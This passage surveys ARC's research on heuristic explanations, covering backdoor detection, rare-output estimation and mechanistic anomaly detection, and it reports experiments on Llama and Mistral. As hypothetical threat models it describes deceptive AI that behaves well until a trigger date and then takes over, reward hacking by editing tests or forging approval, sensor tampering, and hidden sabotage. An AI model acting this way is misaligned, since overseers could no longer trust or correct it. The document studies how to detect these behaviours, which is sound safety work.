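Defence can be much easier for more restricted classes. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random bits, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The defender only has to count the checks the tree makes on the suspicious input and raise the alarm if there are 30 or more. Fewer than one in a million random inputs take that many checks. On the trigger, f and f* must make at least 60 checks between them, or they would disagree on too many inputs. Because the trigger is random, f almost certainly makes fewer than 30 of these checks, so f* makes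 more than 30.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its answer without running the tree on other inputs. They don't know whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which are much shallower than general circuits, also have an efficient defence. A simple mechanistic check that looks for gates with an unusual pattern of inputs can fail even on Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which the trigger gives no gate such a pattern. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that outputs 1 on the trigger but almost never on random inputs.

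### Watching the structure form

ARC proposes to handle obfuscation by watching training and recording structure as it enters the weights. In the backdoor proof, a defender with the original key could compute the right answer on the suspicious input and compare it with the function's answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training process might provide similar help, because developers have access to all of it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction but could plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense.

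According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, whenever the model learns something, the estimator's explanation should gain the same information, including scientific facts that no human knows and rules of thumb such as which moves to consider in Go. Its author thinks that extracting all of this from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that doing so during training is likely to be possible. He says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is inherently honest.

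This reply makes the theory less general in another way, because it doesn't help someone who has only the finished weights. It is also unproven, since the key makes the backdoor easy to detect but nobody has shown that a training record contains anything as useful. Christiano and colleagues call for new versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made. They also want versions that restrict the attacker differently, because deceptive alignment doesn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

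## Do the methods work on trained networks?

So far, ARC has matched sampling only on trained networks with a few dozen weights, which its researchers had to analyse by hand. The algorithm for wide random networks relies on the weights being random, and training makes them less random. ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

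### Why training breaks the estimates

Cumulant propagation drops all cumulants above a chosen order. This causes little error in a wide network with random weights, where the dropped cumulants mostly cancel out, but training can produce weights that make them add up.

For example, suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated neurons with average 0 and variance 1, and every third-order cumulant is either 1/4,096 or −1/4,096. Each neuron has a sign, and the sign of each cumulant is the product of the signs of its three neurons. A neuron in the next layer adds up the 256 values with weights of 1/16 or −1/16. If the signs of the weights are random, the third cumulant of the sum is typically about as small as the individual ones. If each weight has the same sign as its neuron, all 256³ contributions are positive, and the third cumulant of the sum is 256³ × (1/16)³ × 1/4,096 = 1.

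Covariance propagation treats the sum as Gaussian in both cases, so it estimates that the sum exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs. But a sum with a third cumulant of 1 might follow a gamma distribution, for instance, and would then exceed 3 about once in 97 inputs. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example. However, the signs of cumulants of any order k can match in the same way, which enlarges the cumulants by a factor of 16ᵏ, so there is no order at which it is safe to stop.

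Tracking every term would take far too long. ARC suspects that the estimator could instead use some kind of advice specifying which higher-order terms matter in a particular network.

### Explaining while training

The matching sampling principle only claims that a suitable explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also gives a "train and explain" version, which claims that an algorithm can find the explanation. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines all the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, follows the training, and produces the explanation E(s).

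The claim is that for every T there is an E that runs in at most a constant multiple of T's time and produces explanations that let the estimator match sampling. The error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts, so the estimator may fail on a few training runs.

The original principle is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited time, so T can produce the worst possible weights and E can produce the most helpful explanation. ARC thinks that whatever limits a developer places on T's time or memory, some E can work within the same limits. If E took exactly as long as T, training would cost twice as much. ARC thinks that would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe, though the cost might not stay that low for large models.

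For a random network, T only draws the weights, and E doesn't need to do anything. ARC's results on random networks therefore satisfy this version too, but they give no information about how to build E.

### A network with one trained layer

In 2025, ARC made its first serious attempt at a trained network, one with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts only the weights out of it, to make the network match some target function. ARC wants an estimator that works for every setting of these trained weights, on average over the random ones. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

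ARC approximates the network's value just before its final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients determine the value's cumulants, which determine the average output. With one standard Gaussian input x, for example, the polynomial might be 2x + (x² − 1), with coefficients 2 and 1. Its average is 0, its variance is 2² + 2 × 1² = 6, and its third cumulant is 6 × 2² × 1 + 8 × 1³ = 32. With many inputs, the coefficients of each degree fill a tensor, which is a grid of numbers with as many dimensions as the degree. Each product in these formulas becomes a sum over entries of several tensors.

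This leaves two problems, obtaining the tensors and adding up the sums.

ARC solves the first problem by including the tensors in the explanation. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tensors up to degree 5 have 111,111 entries, well within the permitted length of about a million numbers. In general, ARC finds that the necessary tensors fit as long as the required accuracy corresponds to fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. It believes that E could learn the tensors while SGD trains the weights, but has not demonstrated this.

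The second problem is unsolved. There are infinitely many sums, and each can take a lot of computation. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the total by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs an efficient way to identify which sums are negligible. ARC reported substantial partial progress in 2025, but no later post on its blog announces a solution. A solution would still cover only a narrow case, since practical networks have many layers and training changes all of them.

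### Structure as compression

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't know what the explanation should contain for deeper networks. Its best guess, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View*, is some form of compression.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A million random bits have a complexity of about a million, because no program can do much better than listing them. Any strange property of a network lowers its complexity. If only one network in 2⁵⁰ has the property, a program can specify the property and then the network's position in a list of the networks that have it, which saves about 50 bits.

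But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure structure. A random string has close to the maximum complexity but almost no structure. Sophistication is meant to measure structure alone. It is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member, meaning that whatever distinguishes the string from the rest of the set looks random. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 500,000 times and writes each result down twice. The string has a complexity of about 500,000 bits but very low sophistication, because "every bit appears twice" describes all of its structure.

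An explanation of a network could similarly describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In the example with 256 neurons, independent random weights would match all the signs with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the explanation describes a distribution in which weights copy the signs of their neurons, the match is no longer surprising, and an estimator designed for that distribution would allow for it. Explaining one peculiar network would then become a problem of estimating the average behaviour of random networks, which ARC has had more success with.

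*A Mike's-Eye View* uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data, to show why the speed of the program matters. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm can, with a random seed, reproduce AlphaZero's weights. This program compresses the weights extremely well but explains them poorly, because running it means repeating the entire training. A longer program could run faster by including some of what training discovered, and a still longer one could be faster again. The author suggests that the explanation might be a whole sequence of such programs, though he says this part of the agenda has "a lot of half-baked thoughts".

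ARC itself doubts that compressing the weights is quite the right way to explain a network. A network might compute a one-way function of its own weights and then use the result. The weights could look random even if the result had a striking pattern, so the explanation would have to describe the result instead.

### Small networks that ARC has taken apart

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in early 2026, is a collection of small RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks come in four families, each trained on a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on a family of RNNs trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of random numbers. It counts such a network as explained if it can estimate the network's accuracy from the weights.

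The smallest network that ARC describes reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After reading both numbers, one neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the list 3, 5, these values are 2 and 0. The score for the first position is 2 − 0 = 2, and for the second it is 0 − 2 = −2, so the network correctly chooses the first.

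The trained network is almost the same, but its weights are slightly off. It effectively compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the positive numbers a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in. In four of the regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ can't cause a mistake. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only on pairs in the thin wedges between its decision boundary and the line x₀ = x₁. These wedges contain about 1 in 13,000 pairs (1 in 2π × 2,048), very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

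ARC also applied surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that went into training, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For lists of three, ARC reduced the work by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. For lists of ten, there were too many regions to go through, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable role and found five among the network's sixteen. After the network has read 3, 7, 5 and 9, for example, one neuron holds approximately 7, the largest number before the latest, and another holds 2, the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others are based on the maximum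 of the list with one recent number left out. These maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons. It is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained network.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
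| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

But building a better network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the network it built. ARC also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximate descriptions, which get worse for the more complex neurons. Readers of the post have since described more of the mechanism. One found that switching off almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, which suggests that an explanation can't leave out the other eleven.

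ARC has made this network a public challenge. The goal is a mechanistic method that matches sampling on average over slightly altered copies of the network, because a single estimate could be right by luck. ARC says that success would be a major research breakthrough, although GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as this network.

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC tried making estimates from a trained model's internals before it adopted the goal of matching sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on ordinary text and computer code. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token.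 They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each method the computing time of only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input normally has a probability of one in a million and the new distribution raises it to one in a hundred, each occurrence is weighted by 1/10,000. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that produce the rare output only in combination.

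The other two methods sample the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate, so they don't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and presumes they are independent, so that any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

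The two importance sampling methods performed best. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came third, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a triggering input. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Reducing an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

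The ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, and lower is better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that fitting this formula requires already knowing those probabilities. It proposes other scores, and a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities. Wu and Hilton also ranked the methods by squared error on a logarithmic scale and got qualitatively the same results, although this score is also undefined at zero.

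Even Quadratic Logit Decomposition isn't mechanistic by the rule in *A Mike's-Eye View*, because it assumes that correlations found in sampled activations hold in general. The study therefore shows that ARC had no method of deduction from the weights to test in 2024, not that such deduction fails on trained transformers.

### Training on the estimate

If an estimator works on a network throughout training, developers could use it to train the network. Ordinary SGD computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing, on a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Mechanistic training, as Wu and colleagues call it, instead adjusts the weights to reduce an estimate of the average loss, which the estimator calculates from the weights. The main attraction is that the estimate could account for a disaster too rare to appear in SGD's samples.

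Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. Mechanistic distillation worked, but was slightly less efficient than SGD with a similar number of operations per step. They suggest this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. The networks were also very narrow for their depth, and the estimates are least accurate on such networks even before training.

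They cite earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 successfully trained small networks in a similar way on real data, for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. That method tracked only averages and covariances. Neither experiment involved a rare disaster, so the main argument for mechanistic training remains untested.

### What should an explanation include?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to doubt that ARC could find useful explanations. In 2025 he described a plan in which a search builds the explanation piece by piece during training, starting with whatever is most important and easiest to explain, until it runs out of computing time. The plan requires a rule for deciding what is important, and he knew of no good one, a problem he called capacity allocation.

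Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a search that favors such connections might use all its resources on physics the model hasn't learned, and never reach the parts of the model that could hide deception. ARC had considered starting from a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that determines whether an action is catastrophic, and explaining only what affects its output. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for finding which parts of the model affect that output.

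One reader replied that SGD already solves a problem like this. It determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives, without an explicit rule, so a search for explanations might do the same. The answer was that SGD only has to learn what improves the model's performance, while an explanation also has to cover scheming, even if the scheming doesn't affect performance.

In a longer reply in 2026, someone who mentions being back at ARC, apparently Christiano, wrote that ARC no longer needs anything like capacity allocation. The estimator is now a family G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. The explanation π contains the structure that the network acquired in training and can be about as long as the weights, so a network with a trillion parameters could have an explanation with roughly a trillion. With a larger budget, the estimator works out unstructured details itself,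 so nobody has to choose which ones to include. For example, it counts the 1s itself for the circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits.

The reply has two exceptions. A very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself, and someone must still choose which facts about the outside world to include.

ARC has tested only part of this answer. On wide random networks, where the explanation is empty, more computing time makes the estimates more accurate. That supports the claim that computing time can handle unstructured detail. Testing the claim about structure would require a trained network and an explanation that an algorithm found during the network's training. ARC has not published such a case. For the network with one trained layer, ARC knows what to put in the explanation but not how to use it efficiently. People, not an algorithm, found the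 explanations of the smallest AlgZoo networks.

The reply also leaves a large part of Matolcsi's worry unanswered. With a trillion parameters to fill, the explaining algorithm may not have to rank facts by importance, but it still has to find the right ones in about the time training takes. A chess-playing network can learn by trial and error that losing its queen is bad. Under the reply, ARC has to deduce how much this lowers the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out a number of games. If deduction takes much longer than trial and error, the algorithm won't be able to keep up with training.

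Matolcsi said in 2025 that he would be given hope by a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. AlgZoo has four families of such networks. In the family ARC has studied longest, ARC has not yet explained a network with 432 parameters.

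## Could explanations reveal good behaviour produced for the wrong reasons?

If ARC could explain why a trained network usually behaves well, it could check whether the same explanation covers a new case, which is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection.

Christiano introduced the idea in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts that the diamond will appear in its usual place. The diamond may still be there, or a thief may tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, as with the smiling face in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

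The reasons for the pictures differ, however. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not appear for the usual reason. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano suggests defining the diamond as not stolen if it keeps appearing for the normal reason.

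### From an explanation to an alarm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts, in these situations, that the diamond will appear safe.
3. Take a new input on which the model makes the same prediction.
4. Estimate the model's prediction on that input using only the reasons in π.
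5. If π accounts for the prediction, accept it. Otherwise, flag the input.

ARC's 2024 paper on unpredictable errors expresses this with an estimator G. Let L(x) be the model's loss on input x. An explanation π accounts for the model's good performance on trusted data if G(E[L(x)] | π), the estimate of average loss given π, is low. When the model also does well on a new input x*, G(L(x*) | π) estimates its loss on that input from the same explanation. Suppose the actual loss is 0.1 both on average and on x*. If the estimate for x* is also about 0.1, the reasons in π are enough to explain the model's performance there. If the estimate is 2, the model did well for some reason that π leaves out.

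Mechanistic anomaly detection checks how a model handles an input, regardless of how strange the input looks. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, contrasted it with ordinary outlier detection in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. With outlier detection, a factory can find bad widgets by measuring each one and rejecting any that is several standard deviations from the average. Under mechanistic anomaly detection, a model that adds two numbers larger than any it saw in training, but uses the same method as before, is behaving normally on an unusual input. A model could also handle an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

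### Deception and reward hacking

Filan raised the case of a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu supposes that training covers only the first 40 days. To explain the model's good behaviour, π has to include the facts that the model checks the date and that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes and π no longer applies. The detector would raise an alarm even if nobody knew what the model was about to do.

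In Christiano's example, a model that predicts videos has a hidden goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion, and its outputs now vary with its strategy. Developers who caught this could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC acknowledges that this might not be enough when the stakes are high, for instance if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe.

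The same method might detect reward hacking, where a model scores well in training in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model might pass its tests by editing them. Filan describes an AI whose developers reward it when people write notes saying they like what it is doing. The AI then starts writing the notes itself. An explanation of the genuine notes would involve people who are pleased with the AI, so it would not account for the forged ones. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer writes that a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking.

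### When a behaviour has many causes

A trained model is unlikely to have one neat reason for its predictions. It might use a thousand rules of thumb that each lead it to predict a stable picture. Even if the trusted data contain no tampering, the model may have assigned tampering a small probability, so a good explanation would include tampering among the possible reasons. The developer then doesn't know which parts of the explanation are good and which are bad.

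ARC proposes assuming that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if at least one such set does not account for the behaviour on that input.

For example, suppose three mechanisms account for 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent of the trusted cases, and ε is 1 per cent. The 9.9 per cent mechanism is too common to be bad. The 0.1 per cent mechanism could be tampering, so the detector flags every input that depends on it.

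This method fails if the behaviour is a mixture of very many parts. Christiano imagines a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. Each kind is rare enough to count as possible tampering, so the detector would flag a harmless input that depended on just one of them. A smaller ε would avoid this but requires cleaner data. Alternatively, the AI could choose its plans so that each reason comes up about as often as it did in the trusted data. Christiano was optimistic about extending the method to real explanations, which don't divide so neatly, but the extension depends on separating them into something like the terms of a sum.

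Xu argues that false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted samples, any mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million has probably appeared. But this limits only how common each unseen mechanism can be, and there could be many of them. With a billion equally common mechanisms, a million samples would reveal at most a million, and a detector that flagged every new mechanism would flag at least 99.9 per cent of inputs.

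### Safe distillation

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC also considers an easier problem called safe distillation. The developers have a slow model T that they trust and a fast model U that they don't. Both do the same task, but U might give good answers only until it learns that it is no longer in training. An anomaly is now simply an input on which U's answer differs from T's. The aim is to detect such inputs in about the time U takes, without running T:

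1. Find an explanation π of why U and T give similar answers on the training inputs.
2. Run U on a new input x* and record its internal computations.
3. Estimate what T would have answered, which is G(T(x*) | π, U's computations on x*).
4. Compare the estimate with U's answer.

If this worked, the developers would get T's answer as well as a warning. This is possible in principle because U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so its activations may contain the information needed to work out the right answer even when U gives a wrong one.

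David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is pessimistic about finding π. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he supposes that U is a strong chess network and T is minimax, an algorithm that works through every possible continuation of the game and takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the minimax search. He sees the same problem when U answers immediately and T reasons at length, especially if T also searches the web.

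The 2026 reply to Matolcsi says that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. That would include the chess network's agreement with minimax, though ARC can't yet explain a network anywhere near that complex.

### Experiments with activations

Researchers don't have formal explanations of language models, so they have used the models' activations instead. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs and check whether its activations on a new input look different. In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues built an early benchmark for a related problem, measurement tampering. It included stories paired with measurements that were sometimes false. They trained classifiers using examples whose measurements were known to be right, then tested whether the classifiers could detect false measurements.

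In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) applied anomaly detection to models with two ways of answering a question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, science, city populations and the sentiment of texts. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions that mentioned Alice, then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

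A detector could succeed just by recognizing Alice's name. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues gave each character 16 different names and tested the detectors on names they had not encountered. When they checked one detector on Mistral, these changes made detection harder, or at least no easier, for every subject except modular addition.

One type of detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from their average on trusted data, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. Another type estimates how much the answer would change if various components of the network had their average activations, which is closer to measuring how the model reached its answer.

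The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives averages over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

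No detector worked well on every task and both models. Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, while the best detector based on changes to the answer averaged 0.85 and 0.73. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions did somewhat better, reaching 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Combining them with detectors based on changes to the answer did not help.

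When Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, only the reason for the answer is wrong, so these questions are the most like the vault. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on them and 0.79 on the questions where Bob's answer differed from Alice's, so it could detect a difference even when the answer was right. But it may have detected that the model had classified the name as Bob-like, without detecting the faulty rule.

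These experiments don't test ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors uses an explanation of how the model works. They infer what is normal from sampled activations, which ARC wants to avoid. The anomalies also had simple triggers, and the models had no incentive to hide them. Neither good nor poor scores on these tests could show whether formal explanations can detect deception. The results do suggest that comparing activations is unreliable. Johnston and colleagues think it may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests.

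In 2022, ARC suggested some tests that resemble the vault more closely. One uses Conway's Game of Life, in which rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns called gliders travel diagonally across it. Two sensors each register whether a particular cell is on. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from the first to the second. A detector should flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same readings by coincidence.

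ARC also proposed testing whether a detector can recognize an input that activates a backdoor, and thought any successful method should be able to do this. The 2024 proof about backdoors in general circuits therefore also limits anomaly detection for someone who has only the finished function.

### False alarms in new situations

Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. If nobody used nanobots in the trusted data, is the diamond still there for the usual reason? In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this case as normal and tampering as anomalous. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different type of drill. His colleagues at ARC thought only something more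 outlandish would trigger them, but nobody could settle the question without an algorithm. Another ARC researcher who replied to him listed false alarms among the objections that seemed most serious.

Christiano raised the same problem in 2022. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a detector might treat a clever new defence and tampering as equally suspicious. He thought this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch deception, because people could examine the flagged cases. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could also still do some things better than any human.

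Xu replied that models already handle new events by applying familiar kinds of reasoning. An AI journalist that covers an unexpected coup the way it covers everything else is not behaving anomalously, though it would be if it started inventing its reports. Filan was sceptical, because an AI running an army during its first coup, or learning a new board game, might be using familiar reasoning only in a very general sense. If the detector's definition of "the same reasoning" is that broad, it could also cover an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over.

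Christiano's proposed solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a new defence stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with the sensors, their readings have a different common cause. The detector looks for a part of the full explanation that accounts for both the agreement between the sensors on the trusted data and each sensor's reading on the new input. Among the parts that qualify, it chooses the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two new readings.

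After a new defence, any explanation of the two readings must include the fact that the diamond is safe, which also explains why the readings agree. After tampering, the detector can explain each reading separately but leave their agreement unexplained, so it raises the alarm. ARC thought this approach plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

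### Half-finished tampering

A later proposal relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose we could delete half of the AI's planned actions and ask what the cameras would then show. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the cameras might show an empty vault because the AI never locked the door, but they would still agree with each other. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, the remaining actions might alter only one of them, and we could detect the tampering because only that camera would show the diamond.

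Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but doesn't see how heuristic explanations would help with it. Another problem is that a plan with 30 actions has about a billion possible subsets, although he expects an efficient search could deal with this. A more serious problem is that a robber might tamper with the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's actions would then leave some cameras unprotected, so the cameras would disagree and the honest AI would look guilty. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

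The AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting some of its actions might then prevent the tampering altogether, so the cameras would never show different things. ARC's answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead. Without the statement that the hired people will tamper with the second camera, for example, the explanation would predict that only the first shows the diamond. But the explanation might include only the fact that the people are competent and will achieve the goal the AI gave them, not how they will do it. Matolcsi also didn't understand what deletion would mean for an honest plan. The explanation of why a guarded diamond stays in place relies on gravity, and he had no idea whether the predicted pictures would still match if that part were deleted.

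The 2026 reply agrees that if an AI built another AI, neither the developers nor the first AI would know whether the new one was aligned. ARC would try to give AIs that do research good alignment techniques, as it does for human researchers, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. The reply therefore narrows what the method would guarantee, but it doesn't show how to detect tampering by a hired agent.

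### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi has a separate objection to using the method against deceptive alignment. A model that seeks power may always do whatever helps it most at the time. It would behave well in training because that helps, and betray its developers after deployment for the same reason. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal would be a larger version of something already in the trusted data.

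Xu's treatment of the model that waits for day 50 gives a partial answer. The fact that the model does whatever gains it power isn't enough to explain its good behaviour in training. The explanation must also include why betrayal never gained it power there, and that part stops being true when the model gets a chance to gain power by betrayal. But a detector that flags every such change will also flag harmless ones, as in Xu's example of a model trained entirely before 2024 that then sees a date in 2024. ARC needs a rule that treats the new date as harmless and the new opportunity as dangerous, and Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed that such a rule must exist.

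### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to turning explanations into anomaly detectors. By 2026 Winer listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, since ARC could instead train a model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophes. He writes that he can't begin to say how anomaly detection would work, and that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. The idea still has no precise conjecture or serious evidence behind it. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well.

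Some people outside ARC are still interested in the problem. An undated personal web page, *MAD Agenda*, aims to propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

Christiano still believes that explanations could help developers train a model on the causes of what they observe, rewarding it for keeping the diamond safe rather than for producing a reassuring picture. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC has done little recent work on this because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. Even with explanations, ARC would still have to define which departures from the usual one should be flagged.

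## What would a heuristic estimate certify?

Without anomaly detection, ARC's remaining plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's post *Low probability estimation in language models* presents such estimates as a possible way to mitigate worst-case AI behaviour, including deceptive alignment. But a developer who gets an estimate of one in a billion billion needs to know how much to trust it.

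### Three meanings of "certify"

A proved bound is a theorem about one network with particular weights, for example, that it gives a wrong answer with probability at most 5 per cent on an input drawn from a specified distribution. If the proof is correct, no later discovery about the network can overturn the bound.

An average guarantee is a theorem that limits an estimation method's average error over random draws of the weights, or of the random seed used in training. If the average squared error is at most δ², then at most 1 per cent of networks can have a squared error above 100δ². But the theorem doesn't identify those networks, and the one a developer deploys could be among them.

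A defeasible best estimate is the value an estimator returns given the arguments it has received so far. It has no known limit on its error, and a new argument can change it by any amount.

| Stage of the programme | Assurance |
|---|---|
| Wide random networks with polynomial activation functions | Average guarantee over random weights |
| Wide random ReLU networks | Good average accuracy in experiments, without a proof |
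| The smallest AlgZoo networks | Best estimate, which agrees with the measured accuracy |
| Trained networks, if "train and explain" succeeds | Average guarantee over random seeds |
| Large trained networks today | None |

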